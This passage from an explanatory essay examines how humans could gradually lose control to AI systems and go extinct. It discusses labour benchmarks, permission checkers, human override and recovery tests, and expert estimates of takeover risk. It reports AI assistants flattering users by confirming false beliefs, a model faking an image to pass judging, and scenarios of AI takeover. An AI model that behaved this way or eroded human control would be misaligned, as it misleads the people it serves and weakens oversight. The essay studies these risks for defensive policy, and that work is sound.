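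A small minority would also need a large advantage or a long time. Suppose successionists start with 5% of the world's capital and their wealth grows by 30% a year, while everyone else's grows by 25%. They would need about 75 years to own half the world's capital. If everyone else's wealth grew by only 15% a year, they would need 24 years. They could get there sooner if they controlled the leading AI companies or an automated army, or if others didn't realise what they wanted.

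If some people refuse to pay for humanity's survival, others can still pay. If people who wanted humanity to live owned 90% of the world's wealth, they could cover the whole cost. To cause extinction, the successionists would have to take away other people's means of survival or damage something everyone needs. An industry that overheated the planet would do the latter even if it stayed on its owners' land, so the people who owned the 90% would need the power to restrain it as well as the money to buy food.

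### Horses, Indigenous peoples and condors

People who can be replaced by machines at work are often compared to working horses. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after steam engines arrived. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread, there were fewer than two million. Horses could always have found work at some wage, but that wage would no longer have paid for their feed. The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and less than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%.

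These figures support the worry that a worker's value can fall below the cost of keeping them alive, even after a century in which machines seemed to leave plenty of work. But horses didn't die out. *Pasture Prime*, from the American farm lender Farmer Mac, describes an industry that is still "alive and well", with horses that serve both practical purposes and pleasure. The United States now has more than six million horses, because many people like them and can afford to keep them.

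Horses were also in a weaker position than people are. They owned nothing and had no vote, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. To end up in the same position, people would first have to lose their property and political rights, or these would have to stop protecting them.

Indigenous peoples had their own property, laws and armies, and many lost most of what they had to newcomers who wanted their land more than their work. The Beothuk of Newfoundland fished on the coast in summer. As European settlers occupied the bays, the Beothuk retreated inland, where they suffered from hunger, tuberculosis and violent attacks. Shanawdithit, the last known member of her people, died in 1829. The settlers could have left the Beothuk enough coast to live on without giving up much. British governors issued proclamations to protect them, but hardly anyone enforced the proclamations.

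Powerful people may also let others starve to get something from them, even when feeding them would cost very little. When the bison disappeared from the Canadian plains around 1880, the government had rations to give to starving Indigenous people, but officials withheld the food from some groups to make them move to reserves.

But most Indigenous peoples survived, and many have grown in number again. The United States census counted about 237,000 American Indians in 1900. In 2020, 3.7 million people gave American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, though part of the increase comes from changes in how people identify themselves. Many of these peoples regained some of their rights through courts, protests and elections because they lived among other humans, some of whom they could persuade. People who depended on AI systems could regain rights this way only if those systems could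 be persuaded too.

Protected species depend entirely on human goodwill. In 1982 only 22 California condors were left. Biologists caught the last wild ones, bred them in zoos and released their young, and there are now more than 500. The condors had nothing to offer in return, but a fairly small number of people wanted to save them enough to do the work and pay for it, and the law restrained many others who didn't care.

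The condor's survival gives some hope that humans would avoid extinction, but much less hope that they would otherwise fare well. A species can survive as a few hundred individuals on land that few others want, and a power that valued humanity in this way might be satisfied with a few thousand people. Some species also aren't protected in time. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, but hunters killed them for food and sport, settlers cut down the forests where they nested, and the last one died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

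### Alive but without influence

If those in power felt about people roughly as Americans feel about horses or condors, humanity would probably survive, and people might even live well. If the economy were 100 times as large as today's, spending 1% of it on 8.2 billion people could give each of them about $22,000 a year, about as much as the world now produces per person.

Some philosophers would still call this an existential catastrophe because of what humanity would miss out on. If people ran only the Earth, as in Bales's example, others would decide what happened around nearly all of the Milky Way's stars, of which there are at least 100 billion. People would also lose the chance to correct their moral mistakes on a large scale, as they did when they abolished slavery.

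Whether that is a catastrophe depends on who gets the rest and what they do with it. Bostrom's definition refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI systems. A successionist might have no regrets if these systems filled the galaxy with lives as rich as human ones. But if they filled it with factories that nobody enjoyed or needed, nearly all of that potential would be lost, even if every human was comfortable.

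Surviving by permission is also risky. Those in power might change their minds, lose a war to somebody less kind, or find a more valuable use for the land. If the chance of any of these happening were 1 in 1,000 each year, people would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to average about 1 in 14,000, and people would have no power to reduce it.

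## How much control has moved to AI systems by late 2026, and how could a loss be detected?

People still run almost every company, government and army in late 2026. But AI systems can do far more paid work than they could a year ago, and people are letting them do more of it unchecked. People keep actual control of this work only if they could take it back. For example, a builders' merchant might have software that could keep her accounts but use it only to draft letters. If she lets it pay her invoices without asking her, she has delegated that job. She still has actual control if she could go back to paying them herself next month without losing her suppliers. There is good evidence on what AI can do, patchy evidence on what people delegate to it, and very little on what they could take back.

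### What AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether AI agents can finish freelance projects as well as the professionals who originally did them. The test contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects come from fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI did at least as well.

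In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the test projects, or about six. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, or about 99 projects, while the next best models listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* completed about 21%. The work is also cheap. In the mid-2026 tests, the judges' organisation capped Fable 5's spending at $150 a project, while the average project was worth $600.

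Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because they come with a written brief and all the necessary files. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If a model does only two-thirds of a task properly, the work still needs someone who can find and fix the rest.

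AI systems are not yet good at finding those faults themselves. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results matched human judgments of older models. The automated judge then gave a newer model, GPT-5.5, an automation rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see how poor the design was. A company that used such a judge to decide which jobs to automate would automate far too many.

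### What people let it do

About a quarter of American businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. But 52% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). In the third quarter these figures were 53% and 16%. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in their mental effort, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026).

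These surveys count a clerk who uses AI to polish an email the same as a manager who lets it choose suppliers. They can show that AI use is spreading, but not how much decision-making people have handed over to it.

People have handed more over to AI in programming than in any other field. According to Anthropic, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Agents were still rare in other fields in early 2026, as the title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests.

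Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In August the company made an automated checker the default for most subscribers. It blocks commands that look destructive or irreversible, and goes back to asking the user after blocking three in a row or twenty in a session.

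This probably made the work safer. In the company's own experiment, the checker stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, while paid testers stopped 13.6%. Among real sessions that safety software had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. People choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The users had clicked "yes" 97% of the time, so they can't have given up much control when the requests stopped.

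Users were more careful about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A programmer who rejects four plans in ten is still directing the work, even if she doesn't read the individual commands. The rejection rate for plans would therefore be more useful to track than the total number of approvals, though it could also fall because the plans got better.

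The figures also show that people might stop checking in order to produce more. According to Anthropic, business customers who use the automated checker submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't, though some of that gap may exist because the busiest programmers adopt it first. If the checker causes even half of the gap, a software company that insisted on human approval would give up a noticeable amount of output, much like the boards that kept their check-ins.

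### What the labour share can and can't show

If machines were replacing people on a large scale, workers' share of income should eventually fall. In American nonfarm businesses, that share was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. (The figure of around 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite covers the whole economy.) But the nonfarm share had already fallen from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, so most of the decline came before people used chatbots at work. Economists have attributed it to foreign competition, weaker unions, the growth of a few dominant companies and older kinds of automation.

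A high labour share wouldn't prove that people were in charge either. An insurer might employ 100 people who approve whatever its software recommends. Their wages would count towards the labour share, although they would decide nothing. If the insurer dismissed 90 of them and trained the other ten to rewrite the payment rules and run the system by hand in an emergency, its labour share would fall even though its staff had gained actual control.

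### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. It lost money at first. Staff talked it into giving them discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

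In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking costs, and added another AI agent as chief executive. Staff could still trick Claudius, but the shop opened branches in New York and London and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to routine procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

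Claudius had more freedom than most shop assistants, but the staff kept actual control because they could have closed the shop at any time and bought snacks elsewhere. The experiment tested whether AI could run a business. To test for a loss of control, the experimenters would have had to leave Claudius in charge until a whole office depended on it, and then ask people to take over. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026.

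### Who's in charge of a conversation?

People can also hand over decisions about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

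In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might already have a clear view but ask the assistant to write her public comment, and submit one that misstates that view.

A transcript rarely shows a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of harm. Its grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because grading a severe case as moderate would count as agreement.

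About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort somebody's view of reality. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

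Most of the distortion came from the assistant agreeing with users, and it rarely invented things outright. Users said they were being plotted against or had a divine calling, the assistant confirmed it, and they built on its answer. Others asked it to write complete messages to partners and relatives, and sent them.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 720, users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018%, or about 270, users had done something they later regretted. Some who had sent messages the assistant wrote said afterwards that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

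To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues graded over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models made fewer plain mistakes, users may have complained less about them, so other kinds of conversation would make up more of the sample. The researchers don't claim to know the cause.

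Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had come to believe something false. So a company that judged its assistant by customer satisfaction could make this problem worse without noticing. Anthropic trains its assistants partly with a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers this model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

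Sharma and colleagues suggest how this could affect humanity's control over its institutions. Before AI systems compete with people, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their members increasingly say and do things that don't reflect their own values, important work will drift away from what people want while people are still doing it. This is plausible for a speechwriter or a judge. But the conversations in the study are mostly about private matters, and an AI-written apology to a former wife, for example, doesn't affect who runs the country. The study also didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, and it left out AI systems that companies use in their own products.

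The study's definition also leaves out most of what the battery company's directors have lost, because it concerns how things turn out for people, regardless of the abilities they retain. Losing the skill of navigating by the stars doesn't count as disempowerment if satellite navigation gets somebody where she wants to go. That makes sense for a motorist, but the United States Naval Academy resumed teaching the skill in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. Under the definition, the directors could be fully empowered, with accurate beliefs and decisions that suit their values, even if they couldn't do without their software.

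One of the study's secondary scales, which grades how much users depend on the assistant, comes closer to measuring actual control. Its highest level is for people who can't function without the assistant. In the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter of users had no working support from other people. A similar scale for hospitals, banks and ministries would be a better measure of society's dependence on AI than any number of private conversations.

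### What could governments count?

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from wages and other capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they propose tracking the share of popular material that people create and how common and deep people's relationships with AI become. For the state, they would track how complex laws are, how large a role AI plays in courts, policy and security forces, and how well ordinary democratic methods still change outcomes. They would also track AI's role in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying.

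Unsupervised spending would be among the easier signs of lost control to measure, because a payment leaves a record and a bank could note whether a person authorised it. It would also give early warning, since an AI system that can pay suppliers can keep a business going by itself. Measuring how much text people still write is getting harder, because readers can't tell from a text whether a person or an AI wrote it. Complicated laws are ambiguous evidence, because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, and a good AI assistant could make them easier for citizens to use.

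The last political indicator, which comes closest to measuring actual control, would be how often and how quickly the government carries out changes ordered by voters or a parliament. If elections went on as usual but agencies carried out fewer and fewer new instructions, formal control would be intact while actual control shrank. Someone would have to judge which instructions were comparable, and a decline might have causes other than AI, since governments also failed to keep promises before AI existed.

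Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a whole economy or state serves people. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and what level of an indicator should cause alarm.

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of the American policy institute RAND suggests tracking changes in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system is allowed to make. Override rates are hard to interpret by themselves. If a hospital's doctors reject 10% of recommendations one year and 2% the next, the software may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading. Planting errors among the recommendations can help show which. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts images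 of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether the screeners react. If the doctors still caught the planted errors, the lower override rate would suggest that the software had improved.

### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if the group chooses an option whenever all the coalition's members want it. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

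A small committee that decides by majority shows how this works:

| Members | Minimal decisive coalitions | With people only | With AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for people to lose agency. They call cutting a five-person committee to three people disenfranchisement, because fewer people take part. They call giving two of the five seats to AI systems AI enfranchisement. People still hold a majority, but they can win without AI support only if all three agree. If the two systems always vote together, they need only one person's support to win. If AI systems hold three seats, they can win without any human support.

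The third way, agenda control, doesn't require AI to have a vote. Suppose a hundred sites are available for a new hospital, and software picks three for a committee of five people to vote on. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of people, but none can choose the other 97 sites. To capture this, an analyst has to treat the software as a necessary member of every coalition that could choose a missing option. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle of the three ways, because people may never learn which options they didn't see.

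In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux present this state as a point towards which one can measure progress. But a council of 27 human governments that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, namely all 27, so the end state is dangerous only if the coalition is small, contains no people, or cannot be changed by anyone.

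These measures improve on the vague worry that AI is gaining influence, and they could reveal a change that no single vote made obvious. But Moon and Boudreaux offer a mathematical framework and don't measure how much agency people have lost so far. An analyst who applied it using only an organisation's rules would also miss the battery company's problem. If the company's board has seven members, it has 35 minimal coalitions of four people, all human, and any of them can dismiss the software, but the directors can't survive the dismissal.

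### Running a service without its AI

Moon and Boudreaux therefore also advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The most direct way is to run a service without its AI for a while, as a recovery test, and record how much work the organisation completes, how many mistakes it makes and how long it takes to return to normal.

Take the city whose software schedules its food deliveries. Suppose that after a shutdown, staff can at first deliver a share *q* of the usual amount, and improve steadily until deliveries are back to normal after *R* days. In total, the city misses

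*R* × (1 − *q*)/2

days' worth of food. If *q* is 60% and *R* is 10, it misses two days' worth, which the shops' three days of stock can cover. If *q* is 20% and *R* is 90, it misses 36 days' worth and people go hungry. Officials in both situations might sign exactly the same number of delivery plans, so a count of signatures couldn't tell them apart. A drill lasting a day could measure *q*, and a longer one in a single district would give some idea of *R*.

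Power companies already run tests like this. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so after a total blackout engineers have to begin with the few that can start without it. North American reliability rules require operators to test those stations at least once every three years.

For AI, the best example comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help experienced doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so something else may have contributed. If the AI was responsible, the doctors had lost part of a skill within months,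 while still performing and signing off every examination themselves.

Programmers show a different kind of dependence. METR, the AI evaluation group, has run experiments in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without. In February 2026 it reported that 30% to 50% of the developers were keeping some tasks out of the experiments because they didn't want to do them without AI. That shows reluctance more than inability, but reluctance also makes a recovery test harder to run.

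Unplanned outages have tested larger services. In May 2021 criminals broke into the computers of Ireland's health service, which shut down its systems to contain the damage. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and it took about four months to restore everything. Patients could still get urgent treatment because doctors and nurses knew how to treat them without a computer. If software had been making the diagnoses for twenty years, fewer staff would have had that skill, and going back to paper would have helped much less.

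AI users had a milder interruption in 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and later restored it. According to The Decoder, the United States government had restricted access to Fable 5, which left only 218 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects to judge. Customers could switch to other models, so the interruption tested their dependence on two products, not on AI in general.

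Switching between models is still worth testing. Demanding that every service work without AI would be too strict, since nobody thinks a city has lost control of its future just because it depends on electricity. People could keep a good deal of control over a system they depended on if they could replace it with an independent one that followed different instructions. A useful test would therefore order a real change of direction, such as buying from different suppliers, and check whether the new system carried it out.

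Recovery tests can also make an organisation look better able to cope without AI than it is. Staff who know the date will prepare, and they can work overtime for a week but not for a year. A hospital that switches off its AI can send its overflow to a neighbour whose AI is still running, which wouldn't be possible if every hospital had to switch off at once. Testing a critical service may also put lives at risk, although having to call off a short drill because people would die is itself evidence that the organisation depends heavily on its AI.

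A drill is also weak evidence about whether people could agree to act in a real emergency. One official can order a hospital to work without its software for a day while every other hospital carries on as usual. In a real emergency, the order might have to cover a whole industry in several countries, and some of those countries would gain by ignoring it.

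## How likely do researchers think this path to extinction is?

Nobody can test whether a whole civilisation could regain control from AI, so any probability that people will lose control for good and then die out rests on judgement. Many researchers have published estimates of AI risk, but most cover a wider event, such as any catastrophe caused by AI. Critch is one of the few who have estimated the probability of extinction through the gradual path alone.

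### Critch's forecasts

In his 2021 discussion with Shulman, Critch described a scenario in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and people die out against their will. He put the chance of this happening this century at 10% or more. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% or less. He framed both figures as bets, saying he would buy the first at 10% and sell the second at 3%. Both were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers more openly and governments were pressuring technology companies. Shulman gave no percentage when Critch asked for one.

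By October 2024, Critch thought humanity would probably die out. He gave a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) and go extinct as a result. He gave another 50% chance that people would survive that danger but gradually cede the Earth to AI, then die from pollution, exhausted resources, war or some combination of these. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to extinction becoming inevitable between 2030 and 2040, with the last person dying between 2040 and 2050. That left a 15% chance of survival, which he hoped his readers would work to raise.

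Critch's 50% falls entirely within the 65% of futures in which people get through the arrival of AGI, and 50 out of 65 is 77%. So he thought that even if developers kept control of the first AGI systems, humanity would have less than a one in four chance of surviving. His main reason was successionism, which "Would anyone pay the cost of keeping people alive?" examines.

One reader objected that any technology advanced enough to cause extinction within ten years could also kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose, so slow industrial change would be unlikely to be the cause. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within ten years, but his forecast runs to 2050.

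### Other individual estimates

David Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that he put "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. His figure isn't directly comparable to Critch's 85%, because by "doom" he meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, even if people are still alive. He said his estimate would fall to 5% or 10% if a future full of competing, intelligent machines counted as good. Most of his estimate therefore depends on which futures he considers bad.

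In the podcast transcript published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he says the most likely course is that people slowly lose control of the army and the state, and then a coup or some other fast seizure of power removes what control they have left. A forecaster could reasonably count that as either gradual disempowerment or takeover.

Christiano gave lower figures in 2023 and put more weight on takeover, at 22%. He added 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete. He gave another 15% to people ruining their future in some other way, such as by creating a permanent dystopia. He gave no separate figure for extinction through gradual loss of control. It could make up only part of the 9%, which doesn't cover extinction that takes longer than ten years.

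In 2026, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated about a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years, and wrote that this was the main reason he expected mass deaths in that time. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. Shlegeris is very worried about AI, but about a different path from Critch's.

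### What the surveys asked

Surveys collect more opinions, but the questions differ. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Kauk (2026) later asked AI systems one of that survey's questions, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled attendees. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about mass deaths, and it published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

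| Who answered | Event | By when | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| 1,321 of the AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| 241 language models | The same | No date | 10% |
| 59 people at the 2026 meeting | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
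| AI experts, if AI advances slowly | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, if AI advances rapidly | The same | 2100 | 10% |

Only the tournament question is about extinction alone. The answers of 5%, 10% and 25% could refer largely to futures in which people survive without influence. One person at the 2026 meeting put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The question about mass deaths excludes a slow decline through falling births but includes a plague that kills a billion people and leaves seven billion alive. None of these questions separates a gradual loss of control from a takeover.

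Individual answers also varied widely around the medians. Among the 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, asked almost the same question beforehand, gave an average answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. Another project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%.

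The language models' answers were much closer to one another, but Kauk doubts that they are independent judgements. The answers probably reflect what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Rogue AI was the most likely cause in 88% of answers, and competitive pressure, the category closest to Critch's production web, was the most likely in 10%. The 10% doesn't measure competition's share of the risk, because a model that rated rogue AI only slightly more likely than competition would still give rogue AI as its answer.

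### Surveys that separate the paths

An older survey did distinguish between scenarios. In August 2020 its organisers wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible scenarios. On average they gave 18% to AI systems pursuing easily measured goals until people permanently lost some of their influence, as in the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. They gave 16% to several influence-seeking AI systems, as in the second part, and 16% to a single hostile superintelligence. War and deliberate misuse together received 26%, and other scenarios 25%.

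These researchers took the gradual path about as seriously as either kind of takeover. But the 18% is a share of existential catastrophes, and in Christiano's gradual scenario humanity survives. Someone who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% and accepted the 18% would give this path a 1.8% chance, and extinction through it no more than that. The median respondent rated their confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6. The survey also predates Critch's production web.

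A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines partly as delegating key decisions to AI in ways that may leave people disempowered. AI pursuing its own goals was a separate risk. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Without new precautions, they gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing such harm.

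Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Their study is good evidence that experts take competition and lost agency seriously, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that some of his co-authors were working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions to which experts and forecasters could assign probabilities. Such questions are hard to word. For example, forecasters could be asked whether people will still receive at least 10% of the world's income. But if hybrids of humans and AI had by then won the right to count as people, the answer might be yes even though most of the money went to machines.

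### Little influence now, or none ever again

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own, but they distinguish two quantities that forecasters often confuse. The first is how much influence people have at a given time. The second, *Q*, is the probability that people avoid permanently losing their influence once a specified dangerous process has begun, so the chance of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*.

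A patient under general anaesthetic has no influence over what the surgeon does, but she will almost certainly be making her own decisions again by the evening, so her *Q* is high. The battery company's directors may have been in the opposite position in the year their last experienced managers left, still able to change course but unlikely to be able to later.

Sienicki and Sienicki define a separate probability, *Q*, of avoiding extinction. Someone could think that people will almost certainly lose their influence permanently but almost certainly survive. Multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each outcome may not give the chance of avoiding both, because the same events may affect both. Estimates that assume different starting events or deadlines can't be combined either, so the answers in the table above can't be averaged.

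### Why the estimates differ so much

One way to estimate the chance of extinction on the gradual path is to multiply the probabilities of four steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for two imaginary forecasters, and its last column lists the section that examines each step.

| Step | Doubter | Pessimist | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
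| Production can run without people | 0.8 | 0.9 | "By what physical routes could people without control die out?" |
| People lose the ability to redirect it | 0.5 | 0.9 | "Why might nobody stop the process while it could still be stopped?" |
| Those in charge do not protect people | 0.3 | 0.9 | "Would anyone pay the cost of keeping people alive?" |
| The conditions for survival fail everywhere | 0.3 | 0.9 | "By what physical routes could people without control die out?" |
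| **All four** | **3.6%** | **66%** | |

The pessimist's result is 18 times the doubter's, although their answers on any one step differ by at most a factor of three. They nearly agree about what machines will be able to do. Their answers on whether anyone protects people and whether some would survive anyway account for a factor of nine, and the first two steps account for the remaining factor of two. If the doubter lowered only the last figure, from 0.3 to 0.01, because remote islands and farmers who own their land seem hard to eliminate, the doubter's result would fall to 0.12%.

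To reach the 77% implied by Critch's forecast, someone would have to give each step an average probability of about 94%. The steps would also have to happen fast enough for the last person to die by 2050. Anyone who shares Timothy B. Lee's doubts about self-sufficient AI within 20 years must put the chance of extinction by this path in that period below 10%, however sure they are about the other steps. Ajeya Cotra, who expects self-sufficient AI much sooner, could give a far higher figure without contradicting herself.

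Multiplying steps can also make a danger look too small. Suppose someone thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right. Averaging their final results gives 35%, but averaging their answers for each step and then multiplying gives only 21%. The second method treats the steps as unrelated, even though leaders who ignored warnings while they could still act are probably also less likely to feed people later. A forecaster will make the same mistake if they judge the later steps by how governments behave today instead of how they would behave after the earlier steps had happened.

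## What could keep human control real?

The two imaginary forecasters disagree mostly about what people will do, which people can still change. If new laws lowered the pessimist's probability that people lose the ability to redirect production from 0.9 to 0.5, the pessimist's chance of extinction would fall from 66% to 36%. Kulveit and colleagues list several ideas for such laws, and others have added more. Most protect only some of the four parts of actual control (noticing a problem, agreeing on a response, carrying it out and surviving the consequences). Most also cost money or slow work down, so competitors have a reason to evade them.

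### Requiring a human decision

The most familiar remedy is a law requiring a person to make or approve certain decisions. Since 2018, European Union law has given people a right, with exceptions, to refuse decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as turning down a loan application. In 2023 the EU's highest court closed a loophole in this rule by holding that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions.

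A bank can still comply by having an employee look at each score, and the law can't easily make the employee review it carefully. At the benefits agency, software makes 2 million decisions a day. If every decision needed a signature, the agency's 400 reviewers would have less than six seconds per case. Hiring enough reviewers to keep the current four minutes per case would raise the yearly bill from $24 million to $1 billion, at $60,000 per reviewer. An agency on a fixed budget will probably choose the six seconds, leaving its reviewers with actual control over hardly any of the decisions they formally control.

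Lawmakers could instead choose a few critical decisions, such as cutting off a district's water, and require enough time and staff to review them properly. They could also require recovery tests, so that people can still refuse the software's advice. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026, neither of which Congress has passed, come close to this for the American military. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, the bills aim to preserve human judgement and accountability and to protect human skills, which people need if they decide to do without AI.

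Armies also show how quickly competition can weaken rules that require human approval. Many warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without it, because a sailor would be too slow. If an enemy's whole command system worked at that speed, generals would want to extend the exception to their own.

### Taxing what AI produces

A tax on AI could support people who lose their wages. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. AI companies often bill customers by the token, and the tax would be a percentage of the bill. It would go to the country where the customer is, so AI companies couldn't avoid it by moving their data centres, and countries without AI companies would receive revenue too.

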